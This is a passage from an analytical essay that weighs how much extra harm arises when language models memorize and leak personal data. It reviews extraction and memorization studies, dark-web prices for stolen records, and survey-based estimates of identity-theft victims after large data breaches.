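That evidence was observational, but *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) ran an experiment. It inserted invented biographies into the training text of new models between 0 and 256 times, with the number of copies chosen at random. With 16 copies, an attacker who knew the rest of a biography could get a missing detail from an 8-billion-parameter model nearly every time, while an attacker who had only the name did much worse.

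The model also memorized the biographies less when the team trained it on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, even with the same number of copies. A smaller model saw the biographies only during the first quarter of its training, and its memory of them had faded by the end. These results are hard to extrapolate to current chatbots because the chatbots are much larger than the models tested, which increases memorization, but their developers also train them on far more text, which reduces it.

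Wei and colleagues also trained models on many differently worded versions of each biography. The larger of these models was better at answering from the name alone than a model that had seen identical copies. A model can therefore probably recall a person's details by name more easily if dozens of websites describe that person in their own words than if one signature containing the details was copied a thousand times.

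ICLE argues that the people a model is most likely to expose are mostly easy to find with a search engine, so leaks of text from the open web tend to add little harm.

Extraction can do more harm when the training data is private. The Enron emails are now public, so extracting them from a model harms hardly anyone, but a model trained on a company's own mailboxes could similarly leak phone numbers that appear nowhere on the web.

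### Models trained on private records

Fine-tuning on private records doesn't always produce a serious leak. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital to write the plan for follow-up care. The names appeared in the input but not in the text the models were supposed to write. The researchers then gave each model the passage before a name and asked it to continue.

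A Llama model with 1 billion parameters got one name right before fine-tuning on hospital records and one after. A Gemma model with 12 billion got 51 right before and 40 after. When any name from the records counted, whether or not it belonged in that passage, the Llama model produced 1,334 different names after fine-tuning. It had already produced 719 before fine-tuning, presumably because the patients have ordinary German names, so reporting only the 1,334 would count many guesses as leaks.

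In this study, the number of times a name appeared in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models produced it. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more. That seems plausible, since the training never required the models to produce the names.

Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, use a cheaper relative of counterfactual memorization to separate memory from guessing. Instead of many models, they train only two, one on each half of a set of records, and subtract one model's log-probability for a detail from the other's:

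log p(detail | model that saw the record) − log p(detail | model that saw the other half)

One experiment tested whether models trained on invented job applications could give each applicant's "portal number", which an unstated rule determined from other details in the application. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and memorized almost nothing. When it was too hard to learn, they tied each number to the applicant's name instead. Real phone numbers are like the hard case because a model can't work them out from other details about a person.

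Models also memorized more when the training set was small and when training went on too long. Memorization kept rising after the models stopped improving on unseen records, until they had received about ten times as much training as they needed. Stopping when performance on unseen records peaked prevented much of the memorization, but it helped least with rare, hard-to-predict details, which are often the sensitive ones. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred patients' records probably puts each patient at greater risk than the German hospital's results suggest.

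Even a careful count of leaks may become inaccurate when the training data changes. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, inserted email addresses into fine-tuning text, each once, and tried to extract them with 25,000 unrelated prompts. They extracted 57 addresses when they trained GPT-2 on half of the set and 283 when they trained it on the full set. Some of the increase came from addresses in the original half. In the most extreme comparison, adding other people's addresses made an existing group leak about 7.5 times as much.

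When the researchers deleted every address they had extracted, retrained the model and ran the same prompts, the model output different people's addresses. New addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds. The newly exposed addresses had already been close to the threshold.

Training on new text could also make a model start reproducing an address from its earlier training data, and such cases made up as much as a third of the memorization in some settings. This usually happened when the new text contained the same name. Removing the overlapping text kept all but 10 of 177 such addresses hidden. So if a company deletes Anna Keller's data, the next version of its model may expose someone else, and if it adds text about another Anna, the model may expose Anna Keller. These experiments used artificial mixtures of text and fairly small models, mainly GPT-2, so the size of the effect elsewhere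 is uncertain. Still, a company that tests one version of a model can't assume that the result holds for the next.

### What GPT-4o says about ordinary people

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what a widely used chatbot model associates with people's names. In the study, 303 EU residents used a purpose-built tool to test GPT-4o on their own names, choosing from 50 kinds of information and saying whether the answers were right. GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time for 11 kinds, including sex or gender (94%), sexual orientation (about 83%), native language and eye color.

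The list also includes the number of people the participant had killed. GPT-4o got this right for seven of eight participants, but it could have done so by guessing zero, without any information about them.

Guessing explains much of the rest. Most first names indicate a gender, and many full names suggest a country, from which a model can guess a language and perhaps an eye color. Accuracy was 50% among participants who thought their name revealed their background and 28% among those who didn't. It was slightly lower for people with rare names than for people with common ones (46% against 50%). If GPT-4o relied mainly on memorized data about individuals, we would expect higher accuracy for rare names, because fewer people share them.

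Staufer and Morehouse reasonably reply that a model that always guessed the most common answer would do badly on people with blue eyes and on gay and lesbian participants, while GPT-4o did fairly well on both. They call this analysis exploratory and accept that GPT-4o may still have inferred some answers from people's names.

One of the prompts contained the first two letters of the participant's true answer, mixed in with about 20 random pairs of letters. A model that has to finish an eye color beginning with "bl" will probably say blue, whoever the person is. The researchers adjusted for what the model would say about an unnamed person, which should remove part of this effect, but I would not treat the blue eyes answer as evidence that the model had memorized the participant's eye color.

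GPT-4o did much worse on information that can't be guessed from a name. It got 2 of 44 dates of birth right, 2 of 30 occupations, none of 9 medical conditions and none of 4 phone numbers. It did better on places of residence, with 7 of 24, though the tool accepted answers as broad as a country or city. The zeros come from few attempts. A model that was right half the time would still get all four phone numbers wrong about 6% of the time.

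Accuracy was also higher for information that participants had seen or put online (61%) than for the rest (32%). This could reflect memorization, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because people's gender is usually online and also easy to guess.

Staufer and Morehouse tested GPT-5, Grok-3 and other models only on 100 famous people and 100 invented ones. Grok-3 and GPT-5 did best on the famous people, and the larger models were generally precise about details such as dates of birth. Facts about famous people are the easiest for models to remember, but testing them reveals the least about marginal harm because the same facts are in encyclopedias. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and chatbots that search the web have another way to find a private person's phone number.

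### Telling a true output from an invented one

Researchers can count leaks because they can check a model's output against a list of known personal data, which an attacker usually doesn't have. In each run of 5,000 near-empty prompts, GPT-J produced about 4,963 different strings that looked like email addresses, and 374 of them (7.5%) were on the Enron list. Some of the others may have been real addresses from elsewhere in the training text, but the output didn't show which. A smaller model, GPT-Neo, produced 1,632 address-like strings from a different set of prompts, and Makhlouf and colleagues could confirm only 27.

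A model's own probabilities can help an attacker identify memorized text in long passages. In the GPT-2 study, the best way of ranking passages produced a list that was 67% memorized text. Probabilities seem less reliable for personal details. Luo and colleagues found that strong hints made models give a high probability to addresses that weren't in their training text. They also tried eight methods of detecting whether a passage with an email address had been in the training text. The methods mostly scored between 0.5 and 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

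Asking a chatbot the same question several times isn't reliable either. Many of the models that Staufer and Morehouse tested repeatedly gave "+1" as a person's phone number, which is only the country code for the United States and Canada.

Models can combine accurate details into false statements. GPT-2 once reproduced a news report of a real murder but named a victim of an unrelated nightclub shooting as the killer. A fraudster who needs one person's name, birth date and address therefore can't assume that the details a model outputs together belong to the same person.

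How much errors in the extracted data matter depends on how much they hinder the attacker. A stalker who goes to a wrong address wastes a trip and may frighten a stranger. A spammer can email all 4,963 addresses without checking them, because a message to an address that doesn't exist costs almost nothing.

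## What stolen-data prices do and do not reveal

A fraudster who doesn't want to sort real details from invented ones can buy stolen records instead. In 2026 sellers asked only a few dollars for an American's Social Security number. That price depends on what the number is worth to a criminal and on how many other criminals are selling the same thing. It usually doesn't depend on what the victim loses, so it is a poor measure of the harm a language model does by leaking the number.

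### What a buyer pays for

Suppose a thief can use a stolen identity record to apply for a loan. The application has a 5% chance of success and would bring in $300, so he expects to make $15. It also takes him $10 worth of labor. The most he should pay for the record is

0.05 × $300 − $10 = $5

If he would also pay $2 to avoid the risk of arrest, his limit falls to $3. The record is worth the same to the thief whether the victim loses nothing or spends $2,000 and most of a year clearing her name.

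Competition among sellers can push the price of stolen data well below the most a buyer would pay. Copying a record costs almost nothing, so a seller with many rivals will accept very little for it. The US National Institute of Justice describes a study of almost 2,000 discussion threads on 13 web forums. The study found that data from a country sold for less when more of it was on offer.

Fake records also lower the price. If a third of the records are fake and the thief finds out only after doing the work, his expected takings fall from $15 to $10. That just covers his labor, so he would pay nothing for the records, even though most of them are real. A list of identities from a language model would have the same problem, since nobody has checked them.

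The main obstacle to exploiting American bank logins seems to be turning them into money. In *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) ask why anyone would sell the login to a $5,000 account for $5. They answer that banks must refund customers for fraudulent transfers, so banks avoid making transfers they can't reverse. A thief therefore needs a money mule, typically someone who has answered a fake job advertisement. The thief might send $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires him the other $8,100. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the victim gets her money back and the mule loses $8,100.

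Most mules can be used for only one transfer, and Florêncio and Herley cite a Cisco estimate that stolen credentials could outnumber mule capacity by 10,000 to 1. If a login sells for 5% of the balance, whoever empties the account gets the other 95%, which suggests that emptying it is the hard part. Their argument covers only US consumer accounts and is now fifteen years old.

### When one more copy adds little

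If a shortage of labor or money mules limits the number of frauds, additional stolen records will mostly go unused. Someone who wants to commit loan fraud and doesn't care whose name he uses can already buy an identity cheaply, so his p₀, the chance that he gets what he wants without the leak, is close to 1. A low price is reasonable evidence that the market is saturated in this way.

Unsold stock is better evidence. *Swiped* (Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues, 2021) analyzed the leaked database of a shop that sold stolen payment cards. The shop listed more than 19 million cards between January 2015 and January 2019 and never sold 60% of them, although prices started at 21 cents. Almost all of the stock was magnetic-stripe data, which criminals use to make counterfeit cards. By 2018 the shop was adding more than twice as many cards a week as in 2015, yet its revenue from magnetic-stripe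 data was flat in 2017 and 2018.

The shop also sold a much smaller quantity of card details for online purchases, and buyers took about 83% of those. One more magnetic-stripe record would probably have gone unsold, like millions of others, while one more set of online card details would probably have sold. But the median prices paid were nearly the same, $13.91 for magnetic-stripe data and $12.61 for online details, so an analyst with only the prices could not have told which market was saturated.

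A large leak can also attract newcomers by making data free. For example, a less skilled thief whose loan applications succeed 4% of the time might expect to take in $12. That doesn't cover $10 of labor and a $5 record, but he makes $2 if the record is free. A leak of a million records might change the market price, though a single leaked record won't.

The saturation argument also depends on buyers not caring whose data they get. A Social Security number offered for $4 could be anyone's, so a man who wants his former wife's number may not be able to get it for that price, or at all.

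### Cheap data can still do a lot of harm

Stolen cards can cause losses many times greater than their sale price. BriansClub, another card shop, sold about 9.1 million cards for $126 million between 2015 and August 2019, or about $14 each. Krebs on Security (2019), a news site about cybercrime, estimated the losses at more than $4 billion by multiplying the number of cards by $500, a Justice Department figure for the average loss per card. That assumes buyers used every card, which is doubtful because banks cancel many of them. But even if only one card in five caused the average loss, the losses would be about seven times what the buyers paid.

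Spam is a more extreme case. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) cites a campaign of 350 million emails that led to 28 sales and earned the spammers $2,731.88. Other people had to store, filter and delete the rest of the emails, which surely cost them much more than the spammers earned. An email address can therefore be worth almost nothing to a spammer even when the spam it receives is a nuisance to its owner.

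*$4 Social Security Numbers on the Dark Web Carry 30 Year Sentences* (Bergeron and Larose, 2026) compares the prices of stolen data with prison terms in 209 US criminal cases. Both researchers work at Flare, a company that sells monitoring of leaked data. The 30 years in the title is a legal maximum, and the average sentence in cases involving Social Security numbers was about 31 months. Cases involving credit cards had the longest average sentence, nearly 55 months, followed by those involving social media profiles, at 47. Health information was the most expensive kind of data in Flare's price list but wasn't among the top three for average sentence.

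Bergeron and Larose rightly conclude that prices and criminal sentences measure different things, but neither measures the harm from one record very well. They note that card cases lead to long sentences partly because these cases tend to involve organized schemes with many victims.

The price is probably least informative when the buyer wants data about one particular person. A woman's new address may be worth a few cents to a spammer and hundreds of dollars to the violent man she left. The many spammers in the market determine the price, since he is only one buyer.

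### What sellers ask for an identity

*Stolen Identity Valuation and Market Evolution on the Dark Web* (Steel, 2019) is the most detailed academic study of identity prices. In November and December 2017, Steel recorded all 115 listings for US fullz on the five main markets that sold them. He left out mailing lists meant for spam, and packages that contained a credit card, because the card's value would have obscured the identity's. Prices ranged from $0.004 to more than $200 per identity, with a mean of $23.94.

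The mean is only a rough figure. The averages Steel reports for the five markets imply an overall mean of about $32, and he doesn't explain why this differs from the mean he reports. More importantly, he averages over listings, not identities. If one seller offers 250 identities for $1, as the cheapest listing in the study did, and another offers a single identity for $50, the average listing price is about $25 per identity, but the average price of the 251 identities is about 20 cents.

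Steel also tested which contents went with a higher price, and only two had a clear effect. Listings with a bank account number cost about $34 more, and listings with a credit score about $31 more. Many sellers advertised the mother's maiden name in their listing titles, but it made no detectable difference to the price.

Only 3% of the listings included a credit score, so the credit score result rests on very few cases. The study also can't show what a Social Security number is worth, because 98% of the listings had one, leaving very few without one for comparison. Steel also couldn't check whether the packages contained what the sellers promised, because buying them would have been illegal.

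Steel thinks thieves have stolen most American adults' identities several times over, so being the first to buy a record now matters much less than being the first to use it for a particular fraud. After Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017, sellers advertised Florida identities for claiming disaster benefits. An identity could still work for this even if other thieves had already used it for credit cards. A new kind of fraud therefore makes all the existing copies more dangerous, but one more copy still adds little danger.

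The most recent prices come from security vendors. *What is the Cost of Your Data on the Dark Web?* (Bergeron and Bergeron, 2026) reports figures from Flare's collection of 348 breach listings. SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026) gives ranges from the company's own monitoring.

| Data about one person | Bergeron and Bergeron | SOCRadar |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | $0.97 | About $2 |
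| Social Security number | About $4 | $1–6 |
| Payment card | About $17 | $5–50 |
| License plate | About $62 | No figure |
| Fullz | No figure | $20–100 or more |
| Health record | About $300 | $250–310 |

Both columns include prices from before 2026. Flare's listings go back to 2008, with the prices converted to 2026 dollars, and SOCRadar relies partly on its annual reports for 2024 and 2025. Both companies also sell services that watch for leaked data, so they have some incentive to make it sound valuable. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Supply & Demand for Your Data* (2022) described a price list that had dropped Social Security numbers because sellers were largely giving them away with other purchases. The safest conclusion is that a stranger's Social Security number costs between nothing and a few dollars.

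SOCRadar's prices fit the theory that buyers pay for data they can easily turn into cash. The company puts a cryptocurrency exchange login at roughly $100 to more than $1,000, and explains that the thief can take the money without the laundering that a stolen card requires.

### How a license plate came out at $62

Flare's price for a license plate is about fifteen times its price for a Social Security number. Anyone can collect license plates for free on the street, so there is a problem with these prices.

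Sellers mostly offer data in bundles. A breach listing might contain names, addresses and bank account numbers for a million people at a single price. To estimate a price for each item, Bergeron and Bergeron used what they call a decomposition model. It divides the price of each bundle by the number of people in it, adjusts for the year, and then repeatedly divides what is left among the types of data, according to which types appear together. Listings for one person and one type of data count for more, because their prices don't need to be divided.

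The method works if the types of data appear in enough different combinations. If a phone number sells for $1 alone and for $5 with a Social Security number, the Social Security number seems to add $4. But suppose license plates appear only in bundles with insurance records, and these bundles sell for $70 per person. The plate could be worth $62 and the insurance record $8, or the plate nothing and the record $70. Both splits fit the listings equally well, and no model can separate the two values without listings that contain one and not the other.

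Bergeron and Bergeron give much the same explanation. They say that plates tend to turn up with vehicle ownership records, insurance data and location histories, and that the $62 reflects the whole bundle. The same doubt applies to their other prices, and the plate stands out only because everyone knows that plates are public. A health record, for example, may come with a name, a birth date and an insurance number, and the $300 could include the value of all of them.

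Even with perfect price data, an item may not have a price of its own. A thief who needs both a name and a Social Security number to apply for a loan would pay nothing for either alone and $5 for the pair. Language models tend to leak fragments, and a fragment such as a birth date could be worth far more than its listed price to someone who already has the person's other identifying details.

### Listings are not sales

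Most price studies record asking prices, since anyone with access to a market can see them. In 2011 Florêncio and Herley knew of no published study that had observed a sale. Researchers have since found several ways to count sales. Researchers writing in The Conversation counted 632,207 recorded sales of stolen data products, worth about $140 million, on 30 darknet markets (sites that require special software to visit) over eight months in 2020 and 2021. Even so, much of what sellers list may never sell.

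Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, monitored a Russian market for stolen browser profiles, which let a buyer impersonate the victim online. The market removed each profile when it sold, so the researchers could count sales by tracking which profiles disappeared. They observed 1,193 sales among 11,357 advertised profiles. Most sales happened quickly, and a profile still listed after six days had a negligible chance of selling. The average price listed on such a market at any one time therefore mostly reflects profiles that nobody will buy.

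Buyers also often pay less than the listed price. At the card shop that Aliapoulios and colleagues studied, discounts averaged a quarter of the list price for magnetic-stripe data, and refunds for cards that didn't work came to about a third of gross revenue. Many of the discounts went to loyal customers, so an outsider reading the website might not have seen them.

The error can become very large when analysts add up the listings. In a report that Herley and Florêncio describe, the security company Symantec found stolen card numbers on offer for a total of $163 million. Symantec estimated their potential worth at $5.3 billion by assuming that each would lead to a typical fraud loss of $350. If a quarter of the cards sold and the buyers doubled their money, the cards would yield $82 million, which Herley and Florêncio still consider high.

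#### Sellers who cheat

Some sellers, whom criminals call rippers, take the money and deliver nothing or junk. On one chat channel that Herley and Florêncio discuss, 22% of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check that every real card number passes.

Herley and Florêncio compare these channels to the market for used cars, where buyers can't tell a good car from a bad one and so won't pay the full price of a good one. Honest sellers then leave, which makes the remaining cars worse on average. In the same way, the risk of meeting a ripper acts as a tax on every deal. Suppose a working card number brings in $35 on average, costs $3.50, and the buyer wants to double his money. If a share q of the numbers come from rippers, then

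$35 × (1 − q) = $7

so q is 0.8, meaning that four out of five numbers are worthless. They chose these figures as an illustration, so the 80% isn't a measurement. Another estimate, for sellers on the less exclusive markets, is 30%.

The argument implies that open markets mostly carry data that is easy to steal and hard to use. Criminals with more valuable data would use it themselves or sell it to partners they trust, to avoid the ripper tax. Open-market prices would then understate what the best data is worth.

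Herley and Florêncio wrote about chat channels with almost no protection for buyers. All five markets in Steel's study held the buyer's payment in escrow, and the card shop let buyers test many of its cards for 50 cents and return any that didn't work. These protections probably reduced the tax considerably. They work less well for identities, because a seller can hand over a real Social Security number that he has already sold to fifty other people.

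#### Old and duplicate records

Stolen data loses value as it ages. At the card shop, the median price paid for magnetic-stripe data fell from $18.48 when new to $2.91 after 20 weeks. Identity data stays useful longer but also goes out of date. In Steel's study, 64% of the listings offered past addresses and only 31% offered a current one, which may be the only address useful to a stalker.

The same record can be on sale in one place and free in another. For *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley collected 1.8 million files on victims of password-stealing software, which criminals had posted on forums and messaging channels for anyone to download. They also found access to some of the same victims on sale at Genesis Market, where the median price was $5. A price above zero therefore doesn't prove that the data is scarce. Buyers may be paying for convenience,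 since Genesis also supplied a browser that loaded the victim's logins.

Duplicates make it hard to count how many people's data is on sale. If ten sellers each list the same million records, a study of listings may report ten million. This overstates how many people the market covers and how likely a given person is to be exposed already. A low price for identities in general is also weak evidence about someone whose data was never in a breach.

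### Data that seldom reaches a market

Marjanov and Hutchings (*SoK*, 2025) reviewed research published since 2010 on stolen-data markets. They found 65 relevant papers and coded the details of the 31 that analyzed data from actual markets. The markets whose opening and closing dates they could establish had an average lifetime of about six and a half years, counting those still open, and a typical study covered only about 17% of that lifetime. Nearly all the papers were about English-language markets, and few covered a market until it closed. Prices seem to have gradually fallen, but the studies differ too much for a firm comparison.

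The data sold on these markets also doesn't match the data that thieves steal. Breaches at hospitals and clinics are common and well studied, but Marjanov and Hutchings found surprisingly little research documenting any widespread sale of medical data. Most claims about its price come from news stories and private companies, which is a reason to doubt the $300 figure for a health record. The two vendors roughly agree on that figure, but a few expensive listings could produce it even if hardly anyone buys.

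Marjanov and Hutchings suggest that researchers may not have looked hard enough for medical data, or that criminals may not often sell it, perhaps because it is hard to turn into money on a large scale. Ransomware gangs that break into hospitals' computers can profit without selling the records, by threatening to publish them unless the hospital pays.

The review also found no research documenting sales of data scraped from public sources. This makes it hard to use market prices to value leaks from chatbots, because most of the personal data in chatbots' training text came from public web pages. Criminals may have no use for such data, or may see no reason to pay for it when search engines and data brokers supply so much of it legally.

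Blackmailers have a good reason not to sell stolen data on markets. They demand money from the people in the records in exchange for keeping the data private, and that promise is worth less if they have also sold copies to others. *Guarding Digital Privacy* (2025) gives the example of the Vastaamo clinic in Helsinki, whose patients received blackmail demands after two breaches of its data.

Blackmail is also an exception to the rule that the data's value to a criminal doesn't depend on the victim's loss. A patient who would lose her job or her marriage if her records became public will pay more to keep them private, so the criminal's profit rises with the harm he can threaten. If a model trained on a clinic's notes leaked such a record, an analyst would find no reliable market price for it, and the patient might be the only person willing to pay.

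## How often an exposed record leads to a victim

Market prices show what criminals will pay for a record, but not how often they use it against the person it describes. Data breaches offer more direct evidence because a large breach exposes millions of people at about the same time, so researchers can check whether identity theft rises afterwards. Criminals already had data on many of these people, so any rise reflects the added harm from one more exposure.

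Alkarmi, Sarabi and Liu (2026) made the most ambitious attempt to estimate how often an exposed record leads to a victim, in *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*. They pooled all six waves of a US Justice Department survey on identity theft, run between 2008 and 2021, with 41,091 victims in total. Identity theft in the survey ranges from a purchase on a stolen card to a loan taken out in the victim's name. Scaled to the whole population, the survey results give an estimated 11.7 million victims in 2008 and 23.9 million in 2021.

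### Victims before and after a large breach

The researchers selected breaches of at least 10 million records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's public database and treated those within three months of each other as one, which left 19 events. For each event, they compared the median monthly number of victims in the six months before the breach with the median for a six-month period afterwards. They tried starting the second period anywhere from zero to eight months after the breach, since victims take time to notice a theft.

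They tested for a rise with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 19 changes by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases. With a delay of one or two months, the rise was statistically significant, at about 175,000 to 190,000 extra victims a month, or roughly a tenth of the usual number. With a delay of three months or more, it was no longer significant. As a placebo test, they repeated the procedure for months without a large breach and found no significant rise at any delay.

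The placebo test matters because the number of victims grew over most of the period, so a later six months would tend to have more victims than an earlier six months even without a breach. But the test is weaker than it seems, because it assumes independent comparisons and many of them overlap. With a two-month delay, each comparison spans 14 months, so 19 separate comparisons would take 266 months, and the study covers only 168. Many months must therefore count as "after" one breach and "before" another. Many of the placebo comparisons probably also include a large breach.

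A more serious problem is that the survey didn't run every year, so Alkarmi and colleagues assumed that the number of victims changed at a constant rate in the months between waves. The breach at Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, became public in January 2009, between the 2008 and 2012 waves. They report 88,956 extra victims a month after the breach. But if the monthly count grew at a constant rate from a twelfth of the 2008 total to a twelfth of the 2012 total, the same comparison would show a rise of about 60,000 even without a breach.

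The 2008 total is doubtful. The Bureau of Justice Statistics (2010), which runs the survey, reported 11.7 million victims over two years, including people who suffered only an attempted theft. Alkarmi and colleagues give the same total for successful thefts over 12 months, so one of the descriptions seems to be wrong. Some of the discovery dates are also approximate. When the data didn't show when a victim discovered the theft, the researchers used the middle month of the quarter of the interview, so it is hard to tell a two-month delay from a three-month one.

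### What a victim loses

The same team estimated the average loss per victim, L in the formula for marginal harm. They added up money the victim never got back, legal fees, time spent on the problem (valued at the average US wage) and treatment for distress. In 2021 dollars, the average was $1,110 in 2008, $853 in 2014, $245 in 2016 and $296 in 2021.

The 2021 figure of $296 consists almost entirely of lost money ($156) and lost time ($138). Health costs add just 80 cents, because distress counts only if the victim saw a professional or took medication. *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021* (Harrell and Thompson, 2023) reports that 10% of victims that year found the experience severely distressing, so the figure leaves out most of the distress.

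It also leaves out money that banks and card companies refunded. Harrell and Thompson put total losses in 2021 at $16.4 billion, or about $685 per victim, including the refunded money. About 12% of victims lost money of their own, with a mean loss of $790 and a median of $100. Averaged over all victims, these out-of-pocket losses come to about $99 each. Alkarmi and colleagues calculated a much higher figure, $156, from the same survey, and it isn't clear why.

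When an identity thief opened a new account in the victim's name, the mean direct loss was $3,430, compared with $620 for misuse of an existing credit card. Only 3% of cases involved new accounts alone. For most leaks of Social Security numbers, the new-account loss is probably more relevant, because a thief doesn't need a Social Security number to misuse an existing card.

Chip cards and changes to the survey could each help explain the sharp fall in losses between 2014 and 2016. In October 2015 the card networks shifted the cost of counterfeit card fraud onto whichever bank or shop hadn't adopted chip cards. Chips made cards harder to copy, and criminals moved to online purchases, which banks refund more readily. But average losses also fell for kinds of theft that chips can't prevent, such as opening new accounts in a victim's name. The Bureau of Justice Statistics enlarged the survey's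 sample by 41% in 2016 and changed its weights, and a few extreme losses may have distorted the earlier averages. For example, victims who knew that a breach had exposed their Social Security numbers lost an average of $328 in 2012, $3,007 in 2014 and $274 in 2016. The bureau changed the questionnaire again for 2021 and says the results aren't comparable with earlier surveys.

More recent figures come from people who ask for help or complain, and they show no consistent trend. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2025) found that fewer people reported identity crimes in 2024, but those who did lost more. The FTC received about 1.36 million identity theft complaints in 2025, 19.6% more than the year before, according to Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*. Complaints are a poor guide to the number of victims,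 since only about 1% of victims in the 2021 survey had contacted the FTC.

### Three breaches, two estimates

Alkarmi and colleagues applied their methods to the data breaches at Heartland, the retailer Target and the credit bureau Equifax. Their lower estimate multiplies the monthly rise in victims by six months and by the cost per victim at the time. The upper estimate is meant to include thefts that happen later.

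| Breach | Records | Victims (lower) | Cost (lower) | Victims (upper) | Cost (upper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartland, 2009 | 130 million | 534,000 | $593 million | 171.8 million | $179.1 billion |
| Target, 2013 | 40 million | 358,000 | $306 million | 5.5 million | $4.06 billion |
| Equifax, 2017 | 147 million | 1.08 million | $264 million | 6.95 million | $1.72 billion |

For the upper estimate, they first calculated a pool of usable stolen records for each month. If M is the number of records exposed in month k, the pool in month t is

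D(t) = Σ 0.8^(t−k) · M(k)

summed over all months up to t, so a record loses a fifth of its usefulness every month. They divided the country's identity theft victims in each month by the pool to get a conversion rate, and fitted a smooth curve to the result. To project the victims of one breach, they multiplied its remaining usable records by the rate on the curve for each later month and added up the results.

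This gives 171.8 million victims for Heartland, more than the number of records exposed. Because the records lose value so quickly, over 90% of these thefts would have to happen within a year. Yet the survey found only 11.7 million victims of identity theft of any kind in 2008 and 16.6 million in 2012. The projected cost is also almost 14 times the same researchers' estimate of what all identity theft cost Americans in 2008.

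The projection goes wrong because the conversion rate attributes every identity theft in the country to recently breached records, including thefts that began with a lost wallet. The database lists relatively few exposed records for 2008, so the fitted equation gives a very high rate for that period, about 54,000 victims a month for every 100,000 usable records when the Heartland breach became public. (The paper's text gives 75,205, which doesn't match the equation.) Heartland then added 130 million records to the pool, but the smooth curve barely changed, so the model applied nearly the same rate to all of them.

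### The case for saturation

Alkarmi and colleagues argue that the market for stolen data is saturated. The Equifax breach exposed more records than the Heartland breach, but its projected cost is about a hundredth as large. They suggest that many of the people affected had already had their data stolen by 2017, so another copy did little further harm. They also point out that Equifax's settlement, capped at $700 million, exceeded the lower estimate of the breach's cost, while the Heartland and Target settlements were far below the lower estimates for those breaches.

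The first comparison depends on the impossible Heartland projection. The lower estimates don't support the argument either. They imply about 4 victims per thousand records for Heartland, 9 for Target and 7 for Equifax. If saturation were strong, we'd expect Equifax to have the fewest victims per record, but it has more than Heartland. Equifax's total cost is lower only because the average loss per victim fell from $1,110 to $244. A large settlement can reflect tougher regulators as easily as a harmless breach.

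The falling conversion rate is weak evidence of saturation because it is an average. Suppose 20 million people a year become victims for reasons unrelated to breaches, while the number of exposed records rises from 50 million to a billion. The conversion rate falls by 95%, although an extra record causes no harm throughout. To measure saturation, researchers would need to know how many thefts an additional record causes and how that number changes as records accumulate.

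Part of the apparent growth in exposed records may also come from better reporting. *More Than a Suspect* (Bisogni and Asghari, 2020) estimates that the number of known breaches in a state rose by about 28% when its attorney general began publishing the notices that companies must send. Most states passed their notification laws between 2005 and 2009, and the last two followed in 2018. If the count of exposed records for 2008 is less complete than the count for 2018, the conversion rate calculated for 2008 is too high and the decline since then looks steeper than it was.

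In a second model, Alkarmi and colleagues estimated how many different people the breaches had exposed, instead of counting records. With their main settings, if μ is the share of the population already exposed, r the number of newly breached records and N the population, then

1 − μ(new) = (1 − μ(old)) · exp(−1.4 · r / N)

A breach with half as many records as there are people cuts the unexposed share roughly in half, from 100% to 50% the first time and from 50% to 25% the second. The number of victims per newly exposed person then stays close to one. This apparent fit can't prove that new breaches increasingly hit people who were already exposed, because the equation is based on that assumption. A ratio of one to one is also hard to believe, since the researchers note that the vast majority of exposed people never become victims.

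Better fraud detection would also reduce the number of victims per record, and they accept that it probably did. Which explanation is right matters for leaks from language models, because better fraud detection would reduce the harm from a leaked Social Security number for everyone, while saturation would reduce it only for people whose numbers criminals already have.

Saturation is still likely for some kinds of data, but the stolen-card shop's unsold stock is better evidence for it than this study.

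#### Equifax is a poor test

The three breaches also exposed different data. Heartland and Target lost the details of payment cards, which banks can cancel, while Equifax lost Social Security numbers, which people rarely change. The projection treats all records alike and assumes they lose about 93% of their usefulness in a year. That might be reasonable for a card, but a thief can use a Social Security number for decades. In the 2021 survey, breach victims whose Social Security numbers had been exposed lost $337 on average, compared with $156 for other breach victims.

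Identity thieves may never have had the Equifax data. In 2020 US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with stealing it, and nobody has publicly confirmed that anyone offered it for sale. If the hackers were collecting intelligence, they had little reason to sell the records to thieves. The breach might then have caused hardly any identity theft because of who took the data, and this would not be evidence for or against saturation.

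If ordinary criminals never got the Equifax data, we would also have reason to doubt the lower estimates. The largest of the three rises, 179,889 victims a month, followed the Equifax breach, even though the survey's yearly total fell from 25.6 million in 2016 to 23.5 million in 2018. Something else would have to explain that rise, such as other breaches or the switch from interpolated figures back to survey data. The same things could have affected the results for Heartland and Target.

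### Other evidence on breaches and identity theft

Bisogni and Asghari compared breaches with identity theft complaints in the 50 US states from 2005 to 2017. The correlation was 0.77, but it fell to 0.42 when they adjusted complaints for population, and to 0.23 when they also adjusted breaches for the number of companies. Much of the original correlation therefore arose because large states have more breaches and more complaints.

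The researchers also estimated that a 1% increase in breached records was associated with a 1% increase in identity theft, plus or minus 1%. This estimate is uncertain because the range includes zero and because the researchers used national totals of breached records, having no counts for each state. If the estimate were accurate, thefts would grow in proportion to records, with no saturation.

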